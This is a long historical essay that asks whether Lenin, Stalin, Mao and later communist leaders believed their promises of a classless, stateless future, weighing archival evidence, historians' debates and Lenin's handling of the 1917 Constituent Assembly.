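# Whether communist leaders sincerely believed their promises of future equality

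## What communist leaders promised and what it means to ask if they believed it

Communist parties ruled the Soviet Union from 1917 to 1991 and have ruled China since 1949. In both countries a small group of leaders took nearly all political power and defended this as temporary. They said one party would rule for now, by force where necessary, and would later give way to a society without classes, with plenty for everyone and no state to coerce anybody. That society never came, and historians still disagree about whether the leaders expected it to come or used the promise to gain and keep power.

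It is hard to tell from a speech whether a leader believed his promises, because a believer and a fraud may use the same words. In October 1920 Vladimir Lenin, the founder of the Soviet state, told a congress of the Young Communist League that people of fifty could not expect to see a communist society, but that the fifteen-year-olds would be living in one "in ten or twenty years' time". Lenin, who was fifty himself, could have said this sincerely, knowing that he would not live to see the result. He could also have said it without believing it, because the date was near enough to motivate teenagers to work but too distant for anyone to hold him to it.

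### The promise

In 1919, Nikolai Bukharin and Yevgeni Preobrazhensky, two leading members of Lenin's Bolshevik party, set out the promise for ordinary readers in a textbook, *The ABC of Communism*. It described a future in which society as a whole would own the factories and the land, and money would lose its use. Goods would go into communal warehouses, and people would take what they needed. Bukharin and Preobrazhensky argued that people would not take too much, just as nobody who wants one seat on a tram buys three tickets. Nobody would manage a factory for life either. A person might do office work today, make soap tomorrow and work in a steam laundry the month after.

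Marxists hold that the state is a tool one class uses to keep down another, so a classless society would not need one. There would be no ministers, no laws and no "police and prisons". Statistical offices with a changing staff would work out what to produce, and people would follow the figures as an orchestra follows its conductor. Equality meant that no class would live off another and that everyone's needs would be met. It did not mean equal portions, an idea that Bukharin and Preobrazhensky called absurd.

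They expected two or three generations to grow up under the new conditions before the workers' state could do without punishments. Lenin had been even more cautious in *The State and Revolution* (1917), where he called the final stage a forecast and refused to say when it would come.

Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese party, made the same promise on the eve of victory. In *On the People's Democratic Dictatorship*, Mao (1949) compared a party to a man, who grows old and dies, and said that parties and the state machinery would wither away once classes disappeared. He asked himself whether communists wanted to abolish state power and answered, "Yes, we do, but not right now". Foreign imperialism, domestic reaction and classes still existed, so the task for the present was to strengthen the army, the police and the courts. Joseph Stalin, Lenin's successor, had already made this a general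 rule. According to *State and Law under Socialism*, a work by Soviet legal theorists, he told a party congress that the way to reach a stateless society was to strengthen the state's authority by every possible means.

The leaders promised to give up power once certain conditions were met, but they alone would decide when that was. A sincere revolutionary with real enemies might well want this arrangement, but it would equally suit a dictator who meant to stay in power for good.

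### The main events, and the date that kept moving

| Years | Events |
|---|---|
| 1917 | The Bolsheviks seize power in Russia. |
| 1918–1921 | Civil war. Under War Communism the government seizes grain, nationalizes industry and bans private trade. |
| 1921 to the late 1920s | The New Economic Policy (NEP) brings a partial return to markets. Lenin dies in 1924, and Stalin defeats his rivals. |
| 1929–1933 | Collectivization: the state forces peasants to merge their farms into collective or state farms. Millions die in a famine. |
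| 1936–1938 | Stalin's purges. The secret police shoot hundreds of thousands of people, among them many of Lenin's old comrades. |
| 1949 | Mao's party wins the Chinese civil war. |
| 1953–1956 | Stalin dies. Nikita Khrushchev becomes party leader and denounces Stalin's crimes in a closed speech. |
| 1958–1961 | The Great Leap Forward: Mao tries to industrialize and reach communism quickly through huge rural communes. Tens of millions die in a famine. |
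| 1991 | The Soviet Union breaks up, and historians gain access to many of its archives. |

Lenin estimated in 1920 that communism would arrive between 1930 and 1940. In August 1958 the Central Committee, the Chinese party's governing body, resolved that communism in China was "no longer a remote future event". The resolution, which appears in *People's Communes in China* (Foreign Languages Press, 1958), gave a rough timetable. The people as a whole would own the communes after three or four years in some places and five, six or more in others. Then, "after a number of years", the state's only role would be defence against foreign attack.

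The Soviet party went further and set a date. Its 1961 programme promised to build communism "in the main" by 1980. *Building communism by numbers* (Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, 2026) traces how the programme was written. Planners had defined plenty in kilograms, with meat consumption per head due to rise from about 32 kilograms a year in 1958 to 85 by 1975. The paper describes the Soviet case as unique and argues that no Chinese document ever claimed to map the road to a classless society within one generation. That is hard to reconcile with the resolution of August 1958, though the Chinese leaders did leave themselves more leeway.

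American journalists were unimpressed. Time's *The Khrushchev Code* noted that Khrushchev had postponed some of Lenin's promises for another twenty years and dropped others, including the abolition of money. The Soviet Communist Party (CPSU) still named communism as its ultimate goal in 1986, five years before the Soviet state ceased to exist. The repeated postponements cast doubt on the leaders' honesty, but sincere but over-optimistic people also miss deadlines and set new ones.

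### Four things a leader might believe

"Did Stalin believe in communism?" combines several questions. A leader has *belief in the goal* if he thinks a classless, equal society is possible and worth pursuing. He has *belief in the method* if he thinks one-party rule, state ownership and force will bring that society about. He has *belief in the reports* if he accepts the particular claims on which a policy rests, such as harvest figures or accounts of sabotage. He has the *intention to give up power* if he plans to do so once the promised conditions are met.

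A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Suppose an official named Orlov runs a rural district for the Soviet party in 1932 and has to deliver its grain to the state. He believes only in the goal. He longs for a society without classes, but he expects force to produce hatred and a new set of masters. He knows the harvest figures are false because his own office made them up, and he intends to keep his post for life because he trusts nobody else with it.

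Orlov might instead have only the belief in the method. He is then sure that collective farms will make everyone equal, as the party says, and he dreads it because he likes having a car and a cook. If he has only the belief in the reports, he is a careerist who thinks communism is a fairy tale, but he believes the villages' figures, sends the grain to the city and is astonished when people starve. If he has only the intention to give up power, he expects neither equality nor plenty and trusts none of the figures, but he has promised the villages an elected council once they have met the delivery plan three years running, and he will keep his word.

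In all four versions Orlov gives the same speech on the anniversary of the revolution and collects the same grain.

Real documents tend to be evidence about only one of the four. In 1938 Dmitry Manuilsky, an official of the Communist International, drafted a new party programme for Stalin. He paraphrased the prediction of Friedrich Engels, Marx's co-author, that the state would end up in a museum beside the spinning wheel and the bronze axe. Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" in the margin twice. Fokin and colleagues think he was laughing at the timing, because with war approaching he considered it naive to talk of doing without armed force. On any reading, the note is evidence that he did not intend to give up power soon. It is much weaker evidence about whether he believed in the goal, since he could have thought a classless, prosperous society possible and still found a stateless one funny.

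In its *Resolution on the Establishment of people's communes in the rural areas* (1958), the CCP's Central Committee stated that farm output had doubled or multiplied several times, in some cases more than tenfold. These claims were wildly exaggerated, and a note on the resolution in a source collection for history teachers lists the illusion of plenty among the causes of the famine. Someone who accepted the figures could honestly have concluded that communism was close. The leaders' devotion to communism does not establish whether they believed the figures.

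Cynicism here means using a doctrine to gain or keep power without believing it. Self-deception means coming to believe what serves one's interests by avoiding the evidence against it. A self-deceiver will pass many of the checks that catch a cynic.

### Where the evidence comes from

Public speech is the most plentiful evidence but nearly the least useful, because every leader had to profess the doctrine whatever he thought. Promises that outsiders can check are a partial exception. Fokin and colleagues point out that the leadership could not easily revise the 1961 timetable without admitting failure, and suggest that this risk helps explain why the party adopted no such programme under Stalin. A cynical leader would have good reason to avoid that risk, though he might not mind it if he expected to be retired or dead by the 1980 deadline.

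Private papers should be better evidence of belief than public statements, because there is no crowd to please, but they are still hard to interpret. While revising the draft of the 1961 programme, Khrushchev warned his colleagues against promises that "we will not be able to keep", but also insisted that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per head by 1970. He seems to have taken the targets seriously, but a politician with no faith at all would also worry about broken promises, since they lose him support. Letters were often sent to colleagues who were possible rivals, and it was dangerous to seem lukewarm in front of them. After thirty years in the party, a man may also use its language out of habit.

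Secret minutes have the same fault, because leaders were still speaking in front of others. They also met mostly to settle business such as grain quotas and appointments, and seldom had reason to discuss whether the classless society would really arrive. The absence of cynical remarks from one meeting therefore means very little, though their absence from thousands of pages would mean more if cynical leaders would sometimes have revealed their views on record.

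Sacrifices made before power was in reach are harder to fake. Under the tsar, a Bolshevik could expect arrest and exile, and a young man who only wanted a career had safer ways to get one. Stalin spent the four years before the revolution in Siberian exile. Such sacrifices are good evidence that a man believed in the goal at the time, but poor evidence of what he believed twenty years later, after he had got used to power. They have almost no bearing on whether he would ever give it up. For those who joined after 1917, there is usually no such evidence, because by then party membership helped a career.

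The Soviet booklet *Soviet People are building a new society* claimed that socialism had made it impossible for one person to live in a villa with dozens of servants. A leader who lived that way was not practising equality, but he may still have believed in it as a future goal and thought that his work entitled him to comfort in the meantime. Frugality is equally ambiguous as evidence of sincerity, since some people want power and have no interest in possessions.

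A leader's response to failure may be the most informative evidence of all, but it is easy to misread. A leader who blames saboteurs and presses on with a disastrous policy may believe in it, but a cynic may also press on if dropping the policy would amount to a confession and lose him his position. Dropping the policy is ambiguous too, since a cynic might do so to protect himself, and a believer might change his method without losing faith in the goal.

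So any judgment about whether leaders believed their promises depends heavily on which signs an observer chooses to trust. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo makes this point about governments judging a foreign rival's intentions, and it applies equally to historians judging dead leaders.

### A test for evidence

Mark Kramer, reviewing newly declassified material on the Cold War, asked whether ideology could explain more than interest or power could. The same idea applies to a single document, which is evidence about a leader's sincerity only if a believer and a cynic would probably have written different things. If a letter is what a believer would write, one also has to ask how often a cynic in the same position would have written it.

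Some invented numbers make this concrete. Picture 100 leaders who believe in the goal and 100 cynics, so that before any evidence comes in, the chance that a given leader is a believer is 50%. Say that 95 of the believers and 95 of the cynics praise the classless future in public. Hearing a leader do so leaves the chance at 50%. Now say that 60 of the believers, but only 20 of the cynics, would defend a policy on grounds of doctrine in a private letter to a friend. A historian finds such a letter. Of the 80 leaders who would have written it, 60 are believers, so the chance rises to 75%. The general rule is

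odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence from a believer ÷ chance of the evidence from a cynic)

which here gives 1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.20) = 3, or three to one.

Suppose next that the historian finds a mocking note in a margin, of a kind that 10% of believers and 30% of cynics would write. Because believers are a third as likely as cynics to write it, the chance that the leader believed falls back to 50%. The same note is stronger evidence about whether the leader intended to give up power. If 5% of leaders who intended to do so would have written it, against 30% of those who did not, a historian who started at even odds should now put the chance that the leader intended to at one in seven.

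Anyone who wrote one letter in this style, from conviction or from habit, was likely to write the next, so later letters add little evidence. Multiplying by three for each of ten letters would give absurd odds of about 59,000 to one.

The conclusion also depends on the starting point. A historian who initially thinks that only one leader in ten is a believer will reach 25% after reading the first letter, while a colleague who began at 50% will reach 75%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree. Kramer's respondent in *Ideology and the Cold War* (2000) agreed with him that new evidence by itself never settles such debates, but thought it could help most where the debate was sharpest. It can do so only if the two sides say beforehand what a cynic's papers would look like.

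## How historians have divided over belief and power since the 1950s

Until the late 1980s, the Soviet government kept its archives closed, so Western historians had to judge its leaders from newspapers, published speeches and the memoirs of people who had escaped. Many kept the opinions they had started with because they had so little evidence to test them against. Two camps formed and argued for decades about how far the leaders' aims explained what happened in the country. That question is easy to confuse with whether the leaders meant what they promised.

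### The totalitarian school

In the 1950s most Western specialists described the Soviet Union as a totalitarian state, in which a single party with an official doctrine and a secret police tried to control all of life. In this view, as Vassilenko (2025) summarizes it in *Bridging the Gap*, either terror kept ordinary people quiet or propaganda had won them over.

The historian Peter Kenez, in *Letters* (2009), called this a straw man, saying that no scholar of the period had thought Stalin controlled everything. He has a point. In the late 1950s Merle Fainsod, an early member of the school, studied the party records of the Smolensk region, which German troops had seized in 1941 and American forces had later captured. He found regional officials disobeying Moscow and peasants resisting the officials, as Galy (2013) recounts in *Creating the Stalinist other*, a history of Western writing on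 Stalin.

The school held that policy came from the top and that Stalin continued what Lenin had started. Leonard Schapiro's *The Origin of the Communist Autocracy* (1955) traced the one-party state to Lenin's suppression of rival socialists. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who advised President Reagan, argued that Lenin had stifled democracy inside the party and put the party under a central office, so that whoever ran the office would run the country. Pipes thought Trotsky or Bukharin might have governed differently from Stalin, but he could not see how either would have come to power.

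Members of the school disagreed about what drove the leaders. Martin Malia, a historian at Berkeley, thought it was Marxist doctrine, which aimed to reach equality by abolishing private property and the market. In *Judging Nazism and Communism*, he wrote that a "party of Marxist ideologues" took power in 1917. On his account, the leaders did damage because they believed in this method. A party of cynics might have done less harm, since it could have dropped the programme once securely in power.

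Robert Conquest, whose book *The Great Terror* (1968) gave the first full account of Stalin's purges, put far more weight on Stalin's character. He thought the purges depended in the end on "the personal and political drives of Stalin", and that Stalin succeeded because he hid his nature so well that his opponents could not believe what he was about to do. If Conquest was right, Stalin could have carried out the purges without believing in a classless society.

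Pipes is harder to place. He wrote that he wanted to show "how evil ideas lead to evil consequences", which seems close to Malia's view. But Sheila Fitzpatrick, reviewing his memoirs in the London Review of Books, noted that he also disputed the common opinion that Marxism, rather than Russian tradition, was the main explanation for the Soviet Union. So historians who agreed that Stalin had planned the terror could still disagree about whether he believed in communism.

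### The revisionist challenge

The reaction against this school was partly political. Malia pointed out that the Soviet Union was growing milder just as the war in Vietnam was discrediting the West. Fitzpatrick, who took part in the reaction, argued in *Revisionism in Soviet History* (2007) that it was also a dispute between disciplines, because social historians were challenging the dominance of political history.

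Galy distinguishes two waves of revisionists. The earlier historians, among them Moshe Lewin, Stephen Cohen and Robert Tucker, still studied leaders and their ideas but denied that Lenin's rule had to end in Stalin's. Cohen thought Bukharin's policy of keeping a partial market had been a real alternative. If he was right, men who professed the same doctrine could have taken the country in very different directions, so the doctrine alone cannot explain the direction it took.

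The younger revisionists, of whom Fitzpatrick and J. Arch Getty became the best known, shifted attention further from the leaders. Fitzpatrick asked who had gained from Stalin's rule and found that much of the new elite had risen quickly from the lower classes. She argued that they were loyal because the regime had made their careers. She remarked in the London Review of Books that Soviet propagandists could have called this a triumph for the workers, but that any serious Marxist could see it made a mockery of the theory.

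Getty's *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985) argued that Stalin had not planned the terror in detail and that it grew out of conflicts inside a disorderly party, with results nobody had foreseen. The book divided historians, and Conquest called it "perhaps the most ludicrous book on the Soviet period ever published", according to The New York Review of Books.

If policy came about this way, a leader's sincerity explains much less. Suppose Moscow orders a check of party membership cards. A regional boss uses the check to expel a rival, and the rival's friends denounce the boss. Moscow reads the denunciations, concludes that the region is full of enemies and sends the police. The leader's beliefs may explain the first order, but local fear and ambition explain much of what followed. Fitzpatrick's newly promoted officials would also have been grateful for their posts whether or not Stalin believed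 in a classless society.

Many critics thought this excused Stalin. When Fitzpatrick proposed a social history with much less politics, *Russian Review* ran sixteen articles on the subject in 1986 and 1987. Kenez wrote there that the revisionists "de-demonize Stalin and his Politburo". Getty replied that he had given Stalin "primary responsibility" on page 9 of his book. Several supposed revisionists denied belonging to any group. Another contributor, Alfred Meyer, observed that neither side denied the horrors and that they disagreed only about whom to blame.

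The sociologist Paul Hollander later made the better objection that a 1993 collection co-edited by Getty traced the terror to personal hatreds, crop failure and local confusion, and avoided the dictator, the system and the ideology. Local confusion is a weak explanation because it exists in most countries and seldom leads the police to shoot hundreds of thousands of people.

The quarrel continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2000 Malia reviewed a new book by Getty in the *Los Angeles Times* and called it an "exercise in denial-with-a-social-science-face". Getty wrote to the editor that Malia was a specialist on the nineteenth century who had never done original research on the Soviet era, and that his criticism was "nonsense". *Historians Still Debating What Fueled the Survival of the USSR* (Gomstyn, 2004) quotes both men, along with a younger historian, David Engerman, who said that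 the argument "ceased to be productive long before it ceased to be active". Malia's attack on Getty's honesty and Getty's attack on Malia's credentials do not help anyone decide whether Stalin believed in communism.

### What the archives changed

When historians gained access to party and secret police files, they found that writers on both sides had been wrong about the scale of the killing. Getty's 1985 book had referred to "thousands" of executions, and another revisionist estimate was in the low hundreds of thousands. Other writers had assumed several million. The Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk, in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015), cites security police figures showing that the police arrested 1.7 million people between October 1936 and November 1938, and that courts and tribunals sentenced 740,000 of them to death. Kenez thought such corrections changed nothing important, because the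 regime was monstrous on any of these figures. That is fair as a moral judgment, but the archives also held the orders for the killing, which bear directly on Stalin's role.

Order No. 00447, which the Politburo approved on 31 July 1937, began the most important of the terror's mass operations. It set a quota for every region. The police were to arrest about 270,000 people, shoot 76,000 of them and send the rest to camps, and a region could exceed its quota only with Moscow's consent. Khlevniuk reports that most historians of the terror now accept that Stalin took the leading part in starting these operations. This supports Conquest's view of who was responsible. It also contradicts the claim of another revisionist, Robert Thurston, that "Stalin was not guilty of mass first-degree murder from 1934 to 1941", which The Moscow Times condemned as dangerous in *Naive Apology for Stalin*.

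Getty gave up some of his earlier claims and admitted he had been wrong to think the local police were out of touch with the central government. But he still argued that Stalin had acted under pressure. In his later account, Stalin wanted contested elections under the 1936 constitution, but the regional party secretaries, afraid of losing, pushed him into mass arrests instead.

Khlevniuk answers that nobody has found any evidence that Stalin planned real elections, or that the secretaries could dictate to him. What happened to the secretaries makes it hard to believe that they could pressure him. Of 58 leading regional and republican secretaries, 24 had lost their posts by July 1937. Eleven more lost theirs that month, and nearly all the rest by the end of the year. Stalin criticized the Yaroslavl secretary Anton Vainov, one of Getty's examples, fairly mildly in March. Vainov had lost almost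 all his duties by May and was under arrest in June. The police shot him soon afterwards.

Historians who agree that Stalin gave the orders still disagree about his reasons. A popular explanation is that he feared a "fifth column" of hidden enemies who would rise up when war came. Khlevniuk thinks Stalin was deeply afraid of this between 1936 and 1938. In June 1937 Stalin told his military council that conspirators in the army had wanted "to make a second Spain in the USSR", referring to the Spanish Civil War. If he meant it, he had what the first section called belief in the reports.

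But Stalin's own police had helped create the reports. That same month a deputy of Nikolai Yezhov, the police chief, told the head of the Western Siberian police to pursue an underground network. The Siberian chief sent Yezhov fabricated evidence of one, and Yezhov passed it on to Stalin. Stalin may have believed it, but his subordinates had good reason to send him what he expected to hear.

The revisionists' work on society held up better than their work on the terror. Fitzpatrick's *Everyday Stalinism* (1999) described people who hid an awkward family background, sometimes with the whole family's help. As Galy summarizes her argument, this concealment worried the leaders, who took anyone with such a background for an enemy. So social history can help explain what the leaders came to believe, though the revisionists had often used it to turn attention away from the leaders.

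New harvest data counted against Conquest's argument that Stalin deliberately used hunger as a weapon in 1932–1933 and that the state held enough grain to prevent the famine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft concluded from the archives that the immediate cause was a shortage of grain. The dispute continues, partly because the famine has become central to Ukraine's national history, as Edele (2020) describes in *Debates on Stalinism*.

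Kuromiya (2007) writes in *Stalin and His Era* that new documents brought agreement in some areas and heated controversy in others, including the terror. Pipes and Malia continued to argue that Stalinism followed directly from Leninism, and Galy finds that historians in both camps used the archives mainly to reinforce what they had already argued.

### The return to ideology

In the 1990s a younger generation of historians turned to culture and took up ideology again, though in a different form. Stephen Kotkin, who later stressed how closely the leaders' secret papers matched their public language, wrote of a "Stalinist civilisation" that Soviet citizens had helped to create. In his account, it was the only way many of them knew of seeing the world. Fitzpatrick remarked, with some amusement, that this was the broadest possible claim of popular support for the regime. Jochen Hellbeck applied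 the approach to individuals by studying their diaries.

Erik van Ree went back to Stalin's own ideas, arguing in 2002 that they had "a strong inner coherence" and belonged to a recognizable Marxist tradition. The same year, David Brandenberger showed how Stalin's regime had used Russian national heroes and myths to rally the population. Coherent writing is only weak evidence of belief, since an intelligent cynic could have kept his doctrine consistent. Using Russian heroes for propaganda does not prove cynicism either, because a committed communist who expected a German invasion might have done the same.

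The labels "totalitarian" and "revisionist" now fit the scholarship badly. Edele rejects as a myth the usual story that revisionists replaced the totalitarian school and a third generation then replaced them. He thinks revisionists never really escaped the older framework. In October 2025 the historian Stefan Kirmse argued in *Revision without 'Revisionism'* that "revisionism" had mostly served as an accusation, and noted that some scholars were campaigning to bring "totalitarianism" back. Siegelbaum, in *A Response to Revision without 'Revisionism'*, agreed and proposed sending both words to the "dustbin of historiography". The 2026 study of the Soviet party programme by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger fits neither label because it follows both the leaders and the planners.

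### Why ideology does not prove sincerity

Showing that ideology mattered, or that institutions or circumstances mattered more, does not establish whether the leaders were sincere.

A leader who privately thinks collective farms are a mistake may still order collectivization if he has risen through a party of convinced Marxists. His rivals would call him a traitor and remove him if he let the peasants keep their land. Ideology would then have determined the fate of millions of peasants because the people around him believed in it, even though he did not.

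Malia's explanation of the Soviet collapse also requires that the elite believed in the ideology, but not that the top leader did. In an article he published anonymously in 1990, he argued that the regime could not survive once its elite began to question the ideology.

Institutional pressures could have caused the terror even if Stalin was sincere. Getty attributes the terror of 1937 to pressure from the regional secretaries, yet argues that Stalin sincerely wanted contested elections. The Russian writer Iurii Zhukov took up this idea and presented Stalin as a democrat defending the people against bureaucrats. The evidence is against both accounts. Fear of a fifth column is a more plausible way to combine institutional causes with sincere belief. Germany and Japan were dangerous, and a leader who believed the reports of traitors at home could have killed innocent people because he sincerely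 believed he was preventing a defeat.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "intention". Saying that Stalin intended the terror means that he wanted it and ordered it. He could have wanted it for the sake of communism, for his own safety, or because he no longer saw any difference between the two. Conquest was as sure as anyone that Stalin intended the terror, and he did not need to assume that Stalin cared about equality.

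Following doctrine is better evidence of a leader's sincerity when it puts his own power at some risk and nobody around him can insist on it. A leader who collectivized to keep his rivals quiet, for example, could have changed course once they were gone. If he pressed on anyway, he was no longer acting out of fear of them.

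## Lenin's motives and his commitment to democracy, 1917–1922

Lenin promised a state in which voters could dismiss any official at any time. Less than three weeks after he took power, his party lost a national election. His response to that defeat is some of the best evidence about which of his promises he meant.

### What *The State and Revolution* promised

Lenin wrote *The State and Revolution* in August and September 1917, while hiding from the police in Finland. The tsar had fallen in February, and a weak Provisional Government now shared power with the soviets, councils elected by workers and soldiers. The book describes the kind of state Lenin thought should follow a workers' revolution. His model was the Paris Commune, the radical government that ran Paris for two months in 1871 until the French army crushed it.

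Lenin wrote that voters would elect every official and could recall any of them. No official would earn more than an ordinary worker, and the armed people would replace the standing army. He thought this practical because capitalism had already reduced most government work to registering, filing and checking, which any literate person could do. He expected people to take turns doing this work until no separate group of officials remained.

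Lenin expected that authority would still be necessary. "We are not utopians", he wrote, and he wanted a revolution with people as they were, who still needed foremen and accountants. They would obey "the armed vanguard" of the working people, and the new state would crush the resistance of the old ruling classes. He expected that a majority could hold down a minority without a special force, so the state would already be starting to wither away.

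Lenin did not explain what would happen if the workers disagreed and some voted for another party. The historian Lars Lih found only two passages in the book that touch on freedom of speech or assembly. In one, as Lih notes in *Light and air of political freedom*, Lenin praised the Commune for institutions in which free discussion "does not degenerate into deception", a standard that would require somebody to decide what counted as deception.

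Two British political theorists, Neil Harding and A. J. Polan, thought this gap mattered more than Lenin's character. Polan argued in *Lenin and the End of Politics* (1984) that the ideal state in Lenin's book had no room for opposition. Its elected bodies would both make and carry out the laws, with no separate parliament to check them. The right of recall was supposed to prevent abuse, but voters can use it only if they are free to hear criticism of an official and to choose somebody else. On this view, Lenin could have believed everything he wrote and still have built a dictatorship. This convincingly explains why the theory gave him so little reason to stop, but it explains less well why he started closing newspapers, since nothing in the book required that.

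### Was the book a manoeuvre?

Lenin seems to have believed what he wrote in *The State and Revolution*, rather than writing it to trick people into supporting him. He collected the material in Zurich in January and February 1917, in a notebook of quotations from Marx and Engels with his own comments. The tsar had not yet fallen, and Lenin had no power and no clear prospect of any. In July, with the police after him, he wrote privately to his colleague Lev Kamenev and asked him to publish the notebook "if they do me in". This request, which appeared in print in 1924 as the *Note to L. B. Kamenev*, is good evidence of belief, because a man who cared only about power would have had little reason to worry about what happened to his notes on Marx after his death.

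Lenin's *State and Revolution* came out too late to help him take power. According to the publisher's foreword to a German edition, *Staat und Revolution*, he planned to publish it under the pseudonym F. F. Ivanovsky so that the Provisional Government would not confiscate it, but it appeared only in 1918. He never wrote the last chapter. In a postscript of 30 November 1917, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces, he said that the revolution had interrupted him and that it was more pleasant to live through a revolution than to write about one.

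The pseudonym shows that Lenin hoped to publish in 1917, so the delay alone does not prove that he wasn't writing propaganda. But the book would have been poor propaganda even in 1917. Long stretches attack how Karl Kautsky, the leading German Marxist theorist, and the Russian Georgi Plekhanov had interpreted Marx. Soldiers who wanted peace and peasants who wanted land would have found little of interest in it. It could have won over educated socialists and some anarchists, and it gave Bolsheviks a Marxist reason to reject parliaments.

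The theory suited Lenin's plans, and he may have found it convincing partly for that reason, which would be self-deception rather than cynicism. Once in power, he drafted decrees on the pay of high officials and on the right of recall, which are collected on the Marxists Internet Archive. He seems to have believed, at least for some months, that the state he had described could work.

### The election he lost

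Two days after seizing power, the new government gave itself the right to close hostile newspapers and called the measure temporary. In December it founded a political police, the Cheka. According to a Library of Congress exhibition text on the audio site Woord, the Cheka was also supposed to be temporary, and the Bolsheviks would abolish it once they had consolidated their power. The constitution of 1918 restricted political rights until one person could no longer exploit another. Again the leaders would decide when that condition had been met. The government dissolved the Cheka in 1922 but replaced it with another political police, the GPU.

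Most workers and soldiers who supported the soviets wanted a government of all the socialist parties. Leading Bolsheviks such as Kamenev agreed, and warned that ruling alone would lead to "political terror". Under pressure from the railway workers' union, the Bolsheviks opened talks with their rivals. Lenin opposed a coalition and got his way by threatening to split the party. In *Year One in Petrograd*, the historian Steve Smith doubts that the talks could have succeeded even with goodwill from Lenin, because the parties disagreed about what kind of revolution they were in. Smith is probably right, but Lenin had not wanted a deal.

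The election was for a Constituent Assembly, which was to write a constitution. New World Encyclopedia's *Constituent Assembly (Russia)* recounts that Russian socialists had demanded such an assembly for years, and that the Bolshevik government at first described itself as provisional until the assembly met. Lenin wanted to postpone the vote. In an account that the British Trotskyist Cliff quotes, none of his colleagues agreed, and he kept telling them they were making a mistake.

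Voting for the Constituent Assembly began on 12 November 1917 by the old Russian calendar, and more than 44 million people took part. According to the Presidential Library's *Elections to the Constituent Assembly began*, the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), a party based among the peasants, won between 39.5% and 45.5% of the vote, depending on the source, and the Bolsheviks won between 22.5% and 25%. The liberal Kadets won about 5%, and the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' Marxist rivals, won about 3%.

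In December Lenin published nineteen theses explaining why the result did not bind him. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Constituent Assembly* sets out two of his arguments. He said the SR vote was misleading because the party had since split, and voters could not choose between the Left SRs, who supported the October revolution, and the rest, who opposed it. He also said the soviets were a higher form of democracy.

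The first argument had some force. Oliver Radkey, the American historian who wrote the standard study of the election, agreed that the SRs' candidate lists, drawn up before the split, understated the strength of the left. But the Bolsheviks won about 24% of the vote and the SRs about 41%, so the Left SRs would have needed nearly two-thirds of the SR vote to give the two allies a majority. The Bolsheviks never held a new election, which could have settled the matter.

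The argument about the soviets is less persuasive because Lenin and the Bolsheviks stopped respecting soviet voters' wishes when opinion turned against them. In 1917 Lenin had a fair claim to these voters' support. Lih argued in a 2025 interview that the Second Congress of Soviets, which approved the new government in October, was properly elected and had a real Bolshevik majority.

On 5 January 1918, guards fired on unarmed demonstrators, some of them workers, supporting the Constituent Assembly. The Assembly met that day with armed sailors present, and the government never let it meet again.

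By the summer of 1918 the Bolsheviks had broken with the Left SRs, their only coalition partners. Rival socialists lost their newspapers and their freedom more gradually than the liberals did, and some Mensheviks were still criticizing the government at soviet congresses after the civil war. The government also treated striking workers as enemies. In April 1919 Lenin ordered "merciless arrests" among strikers in Moscow.

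In March 1921 the sailors of Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd that had been a Bolshevik stronghold in 1917, rebelled and demanded freely elected soviets. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they still believed that the revolution was meant to bring rule by the soviets and not by the party. The Red Army stormed the base across the ice. The same month a party congress banned organized factions within the party. The sailors had asked for much of what Lenin promised in 1917, and because Kronstadt had supported the Bolsheviks that year, he could no longer plausibly dismiss people who made such demands as supporters of the old order.

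### Crisis, or a change of mind

Alexander Rabinowitch, an American historian of the revolution in Petrograd, thought neither ideology nor dictatorial habits explained much of this. The Bolsheviks, he wrote, had to turn from rebels into rulers "without benefit of an advance plan or even a concept". Badcock, in *The Crisis of Revolutionary Power*, describes the situation Rabinowitch reconstructed from party minutes and police files. German troops were advancing on the city, a cholera epidemic caused more than 12,000 recorded cases, and local party membership fell from about 50,000 to 6,000 in under a year. Rabinowitch nevertheless named Lenin and Trotsky as the chief architects of the violence. Badcock thinks he underrated ideology.

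Other evidence suggests that the Bolsheviks had not planned their terror from the start. The journal Revolutionary History cites Marcel Liebman, a Belgian historian sympathetic to Lenin, who found that they abolished the death penalty and carried out no executions for three months. But the crisis alone does not explain Lenin's choices. Kamenev and the other moderates faced the same dangers but wanted to share power. Lenin also tightened control of the party in 1921, when the main White armies were already beaten.

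Lih offers a different explanation, which starts from his view that Lenin was a leading champion of political freedom until 1914. In a 1903 pamphlet for the rural poor, Lenin wrote that millions of workers could not unite while the police banned their meetings and newspapers. Cosmonaut's *Lenin on Liberty* (2026) quotes Lenin's claim that anyone seeking socialism except through political democracy would reach "absurd and reactionary" conclusions.

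Lenin's demands for a free press under the tsar are weaker evidence of principle than they look, because his party needed a free press to survive and a cynic in his position would have demanded one just as loudly. His views may also have changed later. Marot (2014), in *Lenin, Bolshevism, and Social-Democratic Political Theory*, accuses Lih of treating political ideas as static and argues that the upheavals of 1905 and 1917 changed Lenin's mind on important points.

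In 1918 Bukharin gave an awkward explanation of why the party no longer defended a free press. He wrote that it had once demanded freedom for all newspapers because the workers were too weak to demand that capitalist papers be closed. The American Marxist Hal Draper thought Bukharin was inventing a past deception to hide a change of policy. Lih agrees that the earlier campaign was genuine but sees some truth in the explanation, because the Bolsheviks had wanted a free press so that they could organize and educate workers. Once they owned the presses, they could do this without allowing anyone to publish a reply.

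If that is right, Lenin was not lying about freedom in 1903, but he valued it as a tool and could give it up without losing faith in a classless society. In *The four wagers of Lenin in 1917*, Lih describes the decisions of that year as four "wagers", including one on soviet democracy and one on revolution abroad. He finds that Lenin was confident until early 1919 that most of them were succeeding, and then increasingly aware that they were not. Grigory Zinoviev, one of Lenin's closest colleagues, told an international communist congress that the party would gradually win a majority once it controlled the schools and the press. People who expect this can sincerely call their minority rule temporary, but they will also have great difficulty finding out that they are wrong.

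### A hater, a fanatic or both

In 1996 Richard Pipes published *The Unknown Lenin*, a collection of documents from the secret party archive. He found in them "a complete lack of idealism" and told a bookshop audience that "[Lenin's] driving force was hatred", according to *Pipes Discusses Russian History at Book Signing* (The Harvard Crimson, 1996).

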